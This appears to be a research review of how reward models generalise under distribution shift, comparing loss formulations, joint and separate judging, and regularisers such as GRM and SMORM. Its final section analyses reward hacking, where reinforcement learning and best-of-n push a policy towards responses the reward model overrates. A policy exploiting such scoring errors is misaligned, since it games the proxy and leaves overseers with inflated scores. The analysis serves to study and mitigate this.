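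Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not support two other explanations for the difference. The first is that an implicit score depends on the network's vectors at every token, while an explicit score usually depends only on the vector at the last token, and vectors from the middle of a response may be misleading. However, explicit models that averaged the vectors over all tokens still behaved like other explicit models. The second is that the implicit score subtracts the starting model's log probability, but implicit models without this subtraction still behaved like other implicit models.

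### The starting model

The language model that training starts from affects how a reward model generalises, even when the formula for the score is the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher.

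The difference was largest at the start of training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and then stayed about the same. Training on more data reduced it, but it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma. Models built on Qwen still differed from both even then.

The explicit model's update formula suggests that the differences can come from the starting model. Each training step changes the scores of other responses according to how similar their vectors are to those of the training pair, and the starting model largely determines those vectors. If two networks differ in how similar they make the same words' vectors, training on the same preference pair will have different effects on how they score words outside that pair.

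These questions have no right answers, so the experiment shows that the models generalise differently but doesn't show that either is less accurate. The difference can still affect a benchmark score, because reward models slightly favour responses from their own model family. Malik and colleagues found that the preference data had a similar effect. Models trained on Tulu data favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork data did.

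### Separating the loss from the score

A fair comparison of pairwise and pointwise training has to use the same starting model and the same formula for the score. Comparing a DPO model with a regression model with an added layer changes both the loss and the formula, so it can't show which caused a difference. Models compared on public benchmarks also differ in training data. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on varied preferences, the implicit score from Tulu's 8-billion-parameter DPO model averages 55.4, and Skywork's explicit 8-billion-parameter Llama model averages 64.7. Both come from Llama 3.1, but their training data differed.

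In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the implicit reward formula and changed the loss. They sampled solutions to mathematics and coding problems and trained models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The pairwise version used the DPO loss, and the pointwise version classified each solution as correct or incorrect. The familiar test was best-of-n on mathematics problems, using solutions from the same language model that wrote the training data. The unfamiliar test was ProcessBench, in which a model must locate mistakes in solutions with a different format, scored by F1 (higher is better).

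| Starting model | Best-of-n, pairwise | Best-of-n, pointwise | ProcessBench, pairwise | ProcessBench, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 31.9 | 30.0 |

On average, the two losses performed equally well on the familiar test, and the pairwise loss scored 1 point higher on the unfamiliar one. Training the implicit score after every token, with the solution's final result as the label, raised the average ProcessBench score to 39.3, about 7 points above the pairwise version. The log-ratio formula's accuracy on unfamiliar data therefore depends on what it is trained to predict, so the formula need not generalise poorly. However, ProcessBench tests single steps, so the result may not apply to scores for complete responses.

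Razin and colleagues also trained a model with a pointwise loss. It classifies each response separately, answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the response is correct, and the probability of "Yes" serves as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 66.6% under token-level shifts and 61.6% under domain shifts, almost the same as the pairwise explicit model's 66.5% and 62.1%. The implicit model, which shared the explicit model's pairwise loss, reached 60.2% and 72.0%. Accuracy on unfamiliar data varied with how the models computed their scores, not with whether their loss was pairwise or pointwise.

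Which reward formula generalises better depends on the kind of shift. Among models trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model is 10.8 points ahead of the implicit model on paraphrases but 7.6 points behind it on code. Either one could therefore have the higher average OOD accuracy, depending on how many pairs of each kind the test set contains.

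## Does reading two responses together beat scoring each one alone?

Reading two responses together sometimes improves accuracy, but none of the experiments below trains matched joint and separate scorers and tests both on unfamiliar data. In two matched experiments on familiar data, the joint scorer did better by 0.7 and 4 points. When developers prompt language models to act as judges, showing them both responses together usually works better on ordinary chat but worse when the weaker response looks more polished.

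### What a joint scorer can represent

A separate scorer can't represent preferences that form a loop, but a joint scorer can, because it computes each preference from both responses.

Suppose people choose the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy differs by at least 2 points, and otherwise choose the shorter one.

| Response | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 300 |
| B | 4 | 200 |
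| C | 3 | 100 |

People then prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. A separate scorer can match at most two of these preferences, while a joint scorer can match all three. Context also matters in this example, because length decides two of the comparisons but doesn't affect the third.

This flexibility is useful only if the labels contain such patterns. Labels that come from ratings or from a gold reward model's scores can't form loops, so if a joint scorer's judgements of those responses form a loop, at least one of them is wrong. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) looked for loops in Llama 3 models' judgements of UltraFeedback responses. The 8-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C but didn't prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the same in 7.6%. When the models ranked three responses at once, replacing the third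 reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. The experiment gives no evidence that people share these inconsistencies.

A joint scorer could also be more accurate on preferences without loops, because comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one alone. For example, if two proofs differ in one line, a model that reads both can focus on that line.

Some models that take two responses as input are really separate scorers. Suppose a model applies weights w to the difference between two responses' vectors:

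w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B.

The right-hand side is a score for A minus a score for B, as in an ordinary reward model with a linear layer. To represent a loop, the two responses' features must interact, as in the formula a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, where a₁ and a₂ are two features of the first response and b₁ and b₂ are the same features of the second. If three responses have the features (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each one beats the next by 0.87, and the last beats the first by the same amount.

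### Kirin's corrected experiment

In November 2026, after finding errors in the evaluation, Jan Kirin withdrew evidence that a language model represents preference as a comparison between two replies, not as a property of each (Kirin, 2026, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*). The evidence had looked strong when Kirin reported it that April.

Kirin used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model processed each reply separately, with its weights fixed. Kirin then trained small classifiers on the resulting vectors to predict which reply people preferred in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

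| Classifier | Measure | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that compares two replies (the evaluator) | pair accuracy | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | pair accuracy | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on single replies | replies labelled correctly | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The original conclusion was based on the 63-point gap between the two linear probes. But both probes rank pairs by subtracting one linear score from another, so no gap between them could show that preference is a comparison. The two figures also measure different tasks, since labelling a single reply as chosen or rejected requires a cut-off that works for every prompt, while ranking a pair doesn't. When Kirin used the corrected single-reply probe to rank pairs, the probe's accuracy was 60.8%, only 0.7 points below the other probe's.

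The evaluator's 95.2% accuracy came from the order of the replies. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. On the full test set, accuracy is 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked the first reply in both orders.

Scoring each pair in both orders catches this error. Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score with the preferred reply c first and the rejected reply r second, where a positive score means it picks the first reply. Then:

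effect of content = [s(c, r) − s(r, c)] / 2

effect of order = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)] / 2.

If s(c, r) is 1.0 and s(r, c) is 1.5, the April test counts the pair as correct. But the effect of content is −0.25, so the evaluator favours the rejected reply. Counting a pair as correct only when the effect of content is positive gives the corrected figure of 64.7%.

Kirin's April check for order effects, which swapped the replies in 100 pairs, couldn't detect a general preference for the first reply. The scores before and after the swap had a seemingly reassuring correlation of −0.94, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The same bias made accuracy appear to peak at 95.2% after the second pass over the data and collapse to 62.4% by the fifth, which Kirin attributed to the learning-rate schedule. With both orders scored, accuracy rose slightly from 63.7% to 65.3% without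 collapsing.

The errors in the linear probes arose because Kirin split the data by row instead of by pair. Each pair produced two rows, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. For the probe on differences, one row was the chosen reply's vector minus the rejected one's, and the other was its negative. A linear probe without a constant term gives these rows opposite scores, so if it classifies one row correctly in training, it will also classify the other correctly in the test set.

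The same mistake pushed the single-reply probe below chance. For 74% of test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe picked up features specific to that pair and tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. A researcher can catch both problems by checking that no pair has rows on both sides of the split.

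The first correction introduced the last error. Kirin kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, but the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply. Truncation made the texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs, and another 34 pairs were already identical. The probe on differences gave both texts in these pairs the same score, and Kirin counted every tie as a mistake, which lowered the probe's accuracy to 56.5%. Giving ties half credit raises it to 60.6%. Counting identical inputs after truncation detects this problem, and keeping the end of each conversation fixes it.

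To test whether reading two replies together helps, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks on the same vectors. The separate network scored each reply on its own and subtracted one score from the other. The joint network took in both replies' vectors, their difference and their product. The joint network was 65.6% accurate and the separate network was 64.9% accurate, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). Under a rule Kirin fixed beforehand, this result is unresolved, because the interval is not entirely above zero and does not rule out an advantage of more than 1 point. Two secondary comparisons gave differences of −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both ruled out an advantage of more than 1 point for the joint network.

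Using a nonlinear network mattered more than reading the replies together. The network that scored each reply separately beat a linear probe on the same inputs by 2.3 points. But the experiment covers only one family of language models and one dataset, with no distribution shift between training and test. The joint network also received only a summary of each reply, whereas a language model that reads both replies in one pass can compare them word by word.

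### Vehicles in generated driving scenes

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for joint scoring. They generated videos of rare driving events, such as a car spinning out of control, and needed a reward model to judge how realistic the vehicles looked. To create preference pairs without human annotators, they generated each scene with guidance images for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Less guidance produced worse vehicles, so they could pair crops of the same vehicle and know which was better.

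Both reward models used the same frozen image network and learned from pairs with a logistic loss. The joint model combined the two crops' vectors before scoring, and the separate model scored each crop alone. Test accuracy was 95% for the joint model and 91% for the separate one.

The labels follow a fixed order of quality, so the joint model's lead can't come from representing preference loops. Comparing the responses directly may have been easier to learn, but the two models also differed in design. The separate model's final sigmoid kept its scores between 0 and 1, so its predicted preference could never exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.731, however obvious the difference between responses. This limit doesn't prevent correct rankings, but a sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1, which could have slowed learning. Removing the separate model's final sigmoid would make the comparison fairer.

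Zhang and colleagues describe no shift between the training and test crops. But they used each reward model to train the video generator on five unusual manoeuvres, and the joint model led to more realistic vehicles. That comparison relies on example images, and they also changed how they calculated the reward, from raw scores to the share of comparisons each video won.

### Prompted judges

Many developers prompt a language model to judge responses without training it for the task. They can show the model one response and ask for a score, or show it two and ask which is better. Papers on judges call these formats pointwise and pairwise, but there the terms refer to separate and joint scoring, not to a training loss.

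*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its main results favour separate scoring, but it credited a joint judgement only if it was correct whichever proof came first. Under that rule, independent random guesses would score 25%. The last column below instead averages accuracy over the two orders.

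| Judge | Separate | Joint, correct in both orders | Joint, average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% | 64.2% |
| Selene-1-70B | 46.8% | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 18.9% | 32.0% | 45.8% |

When accuracy is averaged over both orders, joint judging beats separate scoring for 12 of the 14 models with results for each order. This comparison isn't fair either, because separate scoring still gets no credit for ties. Several models have separate accuracies far below 50%, which suggests that ties were common. Some of the figures also conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an overall separate accuracy of 50.9%, but its average across the five equally common error types is 11.2%.

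Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026). They asked 12 open-weight models to judge replies to hateful messages on four qualities, using three kinds of prompt. They turned each model's separate scores into preferences or ties, then compared these with the model's joint judgements of the same pairs. Neither separate scoring nor joint judgement agreed consistently better with experts, whether the replies were to the same message (p = 0.073) or to different messages (p = 0.188).

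Four of the models gave every reply the lowest score in nearly all settings, so their separate scores were tied and contained no information. Models that varied their scores could do better with separate scoring than with joint judgements. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies to the same message, its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.353 for separate scores and 0.245 for joint judgements. For replies to different messages, these figures fell to 0.076 and 0.059, so its separate scores were barely comparable across prompts. The expert labels came from ratings of single replies, and about half of the same-message pairs were ties, which may have favoured separate scoring.

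### Superficial differences

Judges that read two responses together tend to pick a winner even when the responses are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction but one had a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of joint comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports a related instability in two small GPT models. Their average score gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale, yet their joint verdicts often changed when the researchers repeated the same question.

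Style can also reverse a judge's preference. Tripathi and colleagues took the response that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it in one of the three styles without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it read the two responses together and 9% when it scored them separately. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that gives most responses similar scores would also rarely reverse its preference. But in a test where a program could check which response followed the instructions, making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced accuracy when the judge read both together and left it about the same when the judge scored them separately.

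In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that whether separate or joint judging is more accurate depends on the test. LLMBar-Adversarial contains pairs in which the response that fails to follow the instruction looks better, while the responses in MT-Bench and the chat part of RewardBench are more ordinary. Each table cell gives accuracy for separate judging, then joint judging.

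| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% / 36% | 52% / 61% | 76% / 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% / 68% | 62% / 67% | 92% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% / 78% | 55% / 68% | 89% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 86% | 52% / 69% | 90% / 94% |

Ties may explain part of the joint format's lead on MT-Bench, where the separate scores were whole numbers, but not its lead on RewardBench, where Jeong and colleagues used a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, which made exact ties unlikely. On the adversarial pairs, separate judging led by 16 points with the weakest judge and only 2 with the strongest. These models are old, so joint judging may show little of this weakness with current ones.

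The judges' mistakes often came at the final comparison. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong joint judgements, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly identified the flaws in the response it went on to choose. They then had judges analyse each response separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67% to 64%.

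### Trained judges on unfamiliar data

A prompted judge has no preference training set of its own, so the distinction used here between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data doesn't apply to it. It does apply to judges trained on preferences or ratings, but their results conflict. Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained on both formats, scored 48.9% on LLMBar-Adversarial when it scored responses separately and 39.2% when it judged them together. On the Lean proofs, which are far from the general preference data that judges such as Selene and RISE-Judge were trained on, joint judging did better for all four trained judges that have results for each order. Without a matching in-distribution score, neither result shows which format loses more accuracy under shift, and the result on proofs is open to the same objection about ties.

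*RewardAnything* tests what happens when the judging criterion changes. Its 8-billion-parameter judge learned to rank responses by written principles, such as a preference for concise language, and was tested on 50 principles that were not in the training data. A judge trained to rank a whole list of responses reached 81.9% pair accuracy. Training on the same data split into pairs gave 73.2%, barely above the original language model's 71.3%. Reading more responses together therefore helped on unfamiliar criteria, but the experiment had no matched judge trained to score each response alone. Conventional reward models that score responses separately reached 63% to 71% in the same test, but their developers hadn't trained them to follow written principles.

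## Can combined objectives or regularisation protect accuracy under shift?

Several additions to Bradley–Terry training have raised accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, by about half a point to 10 points. The largest gains came from training the network to generate text or predict ratings as well as rank responses. Adding a pointwise term that used only the existing preference labels did not consistently improve accuracy.

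### Keeping the ability to generate text

A standard reward model adds a layer with random initial weights to a pretrained language model, and training the two together can damage features the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for this damage by training on only 8,000 preference pairs. They compared a model they trained in full with one in which they trained only the added layers.

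Training the whole network raised accuracy on familiar pairs from 62.2% to 66.1%, but lowered it from 68.8% to 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It made almost no difference to accuracy on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions.

Their method, GRM (Generalizable Reward Model), keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new scoring layer. Both layers use the same vectors, and the training loss is

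(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

The default α is 0.01. In the version that worked best, the text-generation loss is −log σ(β × log π(y⁺ | x)), where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability of the preferred response and β is 0.1. This loss limits how learning to rank can change the vectors, because the network must still be able to predict text from them.

Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. With 400,000 training pairs, GRM was more accurate than a plain Bradley–Terry model by 1.1 points on familiar pairs, 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 points on MT-Bench. With 40,000 training pairs, the gains were 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9 points.

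GRM's default scoring layer is also more complex than the baseline's, which could explain some of the gain. But a version with an ordinary linear layer still beat the baseline on RewardBench, by 71.5 to 68.2 with 400,000 pairs and 69.5 to 64.5 with 40,000.

Another experiment supports the idea that preserving the network's features helps. Yang and colleagues applied the text-generation loss to ordinary web pages, papers and books instead of preferred responses. That text contains no information about preferences, yet accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 79.2% with 400,000 pairs, close to GRM's usual 79.8%. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy was 74.5%, and the gain over the baseline was half of GRM's usual gain.

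### Adding ratings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine a pairwise and a pointwise objective in one model, called SMORM. It has two linear layers on a shared network. One learns from preferences and the other predicts ratings of several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The loss is

−log σ(w · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]) + ‖W h(rated response) − ratings‖²,

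where h is the network's vector for a response, and w and W are the weights of the two layers. Training averages the first term over preference pairs and the second over rated responses, which can come from a different dataset.

The results below use only the score from the Bradley–Terry layer. The ratings can affect that score only by changing the shared vectors, for example by making the network keep information about correctness that it doesn't need to rank the training pairs. All the models are based on the same Gemma model, and Yang and colleagues reported the GRM figures themselves.

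| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley–Terry | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three Bradley–Terry models, averaged | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | SMORM | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three Bradley–Terry models, averaged | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
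| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 40,000 | SMORM | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

SMORM and GRM both improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs without losing any on familiar ones. SMORM's lead over GRM is less certain. On HHH-Alignment, with models trained on 40,000 pairs, SMORM scores higher than the 75.1% Zhang and colleagues list for GRM but lower than the 78.7% Yang and colleagues give.

The baseline figures in the two papers match to the decimal, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have reused them instead of training new baselines. They trained SMORM with half the learning rate that Yang and colleagues used, so the training settings may explain part of its gain.

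SMORM also trained its rating layer on HelpSteer2's ratings of about 20,000 responses, which the Bradley–Terry baseline did not use. The gain therefore can't be attributed to the form of the loss alone. A fairer baseline would convert these ratings into preference pairs and add them to the Bradley–Terry training data.

In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues kept the information the same by deriving preferences from the ratings, but their baseline was regression alone. They compared it with SMORM, which adds the Bradley–Terry loss, and scored responses by their predicted ratings in both cases. Adding the loss raised the RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback.

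This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores about 50. The gain with HelpSteer2 came mostly from the reasoning category, while the chat score fell. Wang and colleagues' much stronger 70-billion-parameter model did not improve when they trained it further on preferences derived from its ratings.

### What SMORM's bound leaves open

Zhang and colleagues justify the combination with a bound that links squared error to errors about preferences, assuming that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted scores, their bound is

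average error in the preference probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × MSE).

The factor of ¼ in the formula is the steepest slope of σ. The factor of 2 is correct only if the errors on the two responses don't tend to have opposite signs. For example, suppose the true scores are 0 and 1, but the model gives 1 and 0, so the MSE is 1. The model then predicts a preference probability of 73.1% when the true probability is 26.9%. This error of 0.462 exceeds the formula's maximum of 0.354. The bound ½ × √MSE, which is 0.5 here, holds for any errors.

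A low squared error therefore limits preference errors, although the model can still misorder pairs with similar true scores. But the bound helps on unfamiliar data only if the error is low on the test pairs, and training reduces it only on the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, joint training gives both layers a lower squared error than separate training. Their proof assumes that one shared network can represent both the true preferences and the true ratings, so only sampling noise causes errors and extra labels always help. If the network can't represent both, or if the relation between ratings and preferences changes on new data, training on the ratings could make the ranking worse.

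### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar prompts

In their main robustness test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and used them on prompts from Unified-Feedback. SMORM also trained on ratings, but only for HelpSteer2 examples that were already in the Skywork data, so it had extra labels but no extra text. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the resulting responses.

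With reward models based on Gemma 2B, the gold score rose steadily for SMORM in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n with up to 405 responses. The gold score rose for GRM in reinforcement learning but fell in best-of-n as the number of responses increased. SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model and a rating model separately and combined their scores. In best-of-n, the combined score did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone, because the rating model was weak. SMORM's advantage therefore depended on sharing the network, not just on having ratings.

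With reward models based on Mistral 7B, neither the Bradley–Terry model nor GRM showed a clear fall in gold score, although SMORM still did best. The stronger starting model may have made the plain objective more robust.

These results all depend on one gold reward model, which Yang and colleagues also used for their best-of-n and reinforcement learning tests. As a separate check, both teams used GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers. GPT-4o rated SMORM-trained policies' answers above those of Bradley–Terry-trained policies in 71% to 76% of cases, and it did so for GRM-trained policies in 68% to 73%. But in those comparisons, the reward models' training data and the test prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, so the results on unfamiliar prompts were not checked this way.

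Both teams also ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That makes flaws in a reward model easier to exploit, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary training.

To explain the plain model's weakness, Zhang and colleagues tracked five attributes of the policy's responses. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised only complexity and verbosity, while training with SMORM also raised helpfulness, correctness and coherence. However, they measured these attributes with SMORM's rating layer, which shares a network with the score that the SMORM-trained policy was maximising.

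### A second team's results with GRM

Zhang and colleagues argue that GRM's two tasks conflict, because vectors that are good for predicting text aren't necessarily good for ranking responses. They trained GRM with the text-generation task weighted at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its RewardBench score ranged from about 45 to 65, always below the Bradley–Terry baseline's.

Most of those weights are a poor test of the method. Yang and colleagues had found that 0.1 was too large. In their formula, a weight of 1 removes the Bradley–Terry loss and a weight of 10 makes its coefficient negative, although Zhang and colleagues may have defined the weight differently. The result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss because that is GRM's default weight, and Yang and colleagues reported a RewardBench score of 66.8 with it, compared with 64.5 for their baseline.

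Zhang and colleagues did reproduce part of GRM's advantage when the reward models and the prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. In best-of-n with Gemma 2B, the gold score fell with the Bradley–Terry model but rose and then levelled off with GRM. In reinforcement learning, however, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then fell, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported that it kept rising. The teams that developed SMORM and the two methods below reported the gains given here for those methods.

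### Penalising large scores

Hong and colleagues trace poor robustness to the way Bradley–Terry training keeps widening score gaps, even in pairs that are already in the right order. A linear layer's score, leaving out any constant, is

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the response's vector, and ψ is the angle between them. The length of w stayed close to 1 throughout training. The gaps therefore grew through changes in h, and the differences between preferred and rejected responses' vectors became larger and more variable. Hong and colleagues argue that this variation makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text.

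Their remedy adds λ × (average score in the batch)² to the loss, where a batch is the group of examples used in one training step. They say this penalises extreme scores, but a batch with scores of 10 and −10 has an average of zero and so receives no penalty. The paper's gradient is for a different penalty, on the square of each score, which would pull both scores towards zero. The paper therefore doesn't make clear which penalty produced the results.

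Hong and colleagues tested the penalty on their four combinations of old and new prompts and responses. The table shows pair accuracy, converted from Kendall's τ as before and averaged over four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

| Loss | Same prompts and generators | New prompts | New generators | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 83.8% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 78.2% |
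| Bradley–Terry with batch penalty | 84.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| Bradley–Terry with classification terms | 82.9% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Bradley–Terry with normalised scores | 81.0% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The penalty recovered less than 1 of the roughly 5 points that the plain model lost on responses from new generators, and it did not lower accuracy on familiar pairs. Normalising the scores, which removes their overall size from the loss, lowered accuracy everywhere, so some variation in size seems to be useful. All these figures measure agreement with a single gold reward model, ArmoRM.

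A test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model suggests that the penalty also weakens the model's tendency to score detailed responses higher. With the largest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the correct response is concise and the incorrect one is detailed. It fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy part, where the reverse is true, and the overall score barely changed.

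### Pointwise terms without new labels

The classification terms in the table above show what happens when a pointwise objective is added without extra information. The combined loss is

Bradley–Terry loss − log σ(r(preferred)) − log σ(−r(rejected)).

The two added terms treat each preference as a separate win and loss, as Sun and colleagues' classifier did. Adding them lowered average accuracy by about 1 point on familiar pairs and by 1.3 to 1.5 points on responses from new generators. Bradley–Terry training without them did better for all four models on all four test sets.

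Yang and colleagues tried a similar loss that added a term only for the preferred response. With 400,000 pairs, this loss raised accuracy by 1.6 points on HHH-Alignment but lowered it by 0.5 points on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, both changes were half a point or less, in opposite directions.

These results make it more likely that SMORM's gains came from the information in its ratings than from having a pointwise term. They aren't conclusive, because regression on several attributes and classification differ in more than their labels.

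### Predicting a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9. The model gets these from the language model's own probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to add up to 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions for the preferred and rejected responses, the probability that the preferred one gets the higher rating is

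P = Σᵢ p⁺(i) × [p⁻(1) + … + p⁻(i − 1)],

and the loss is −log P.

Suppose the preferred response has a 60% chance of being rated 7 and a 40% chance of being rated 5, while the rejected one has a 30% chance of being rated 6 and a 70% chance of being rated 4. A 7 beats both of the rejected response's possible ratings and a 5 beats only the 4, so P = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 and the loss is 0.128. After training, each response's score is its average rating, here 6.2 for the preferred response and 4.6 for the rejected one.

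This objective isn't pairwise as defined in this report, because it depends on the full distributions and not just on the score difference, and it isn't pointwise, because no response has its own label. Preferences still don't determine how good a response is in absolute terms, since predicting ratings of 9 and 8 with certainty gives the same loss as predicting 2 and 1 with certainty.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 130,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, RMB and *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's results by 1.1% to 2.1%. This drop is a better estimate of the method's benefit than the paper's headline gain of 2.9% to 7.4%, which is relative to earlier reward models with different training data and base models.

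In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method didn't reduce accuracy on familiar data. When both the training and test data were role-play conversations, its pair accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 70.4% for Bradley–Terry. When the training data also included general conversations, its accuracy was 74.4%, higher than Bradley–Terry's 73.8% but lower than the 75.3% for Bradley–Terry with a margin.

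An extended version of the method also uses labels of good, normal or bad for each response, and trains the model to put its probability on ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This raised the scores of all four model sizes on the correctness part of *Preference Proxy Evaluations* by 1.1 to 2.1 points. But it lowered all four RewardBench scores, by up to 2.4 points, and three of the four RMB scores.

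*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that the losses came from noisy labels in the general data, which an AI model had labelled and people had corrected only in simple ways. With the role-play data, which people had labelled more carefully, the extra labels raised pair accuracy from 71.3% to 72.1%, and from 74.4% to 75.8% when the training data also included general conversations.

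## Does accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predict how well a reward model works in use?

A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicts fairly well how good it is at picking the best of several responses, but only roughly how good a policy trained with it will be. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and a fixed set of test pairs may contain few such responses.

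### How optimisation creates its own shift

Suppose a policy gives two types of response. Type A has a true quality of 0.6, and the reward model scores it correctly. Type B has a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model scores it at 0.8. At first, 10% of responses are type B. Because type B scores higher, reinforcement learning makes it more common.

| Share of type B | Average score | Average true quality | Average error |
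|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The reward model doesn't change, but its average error grows eightfold because the policy produces more of the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Most test pairs from the initial policy wouldn't reveal the problem, since only 18% of them pair one of these responses with one of the other type.

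Best-of-n causes a similar shift without any training. If the system samples 16 responses from the initial policy, there is an 81% chance that at least one is type B, and the reward model will then pick it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in best-of-n with up to 405 responses. The plain Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest normalised scores, but a gold reward model rated those responses lowest.

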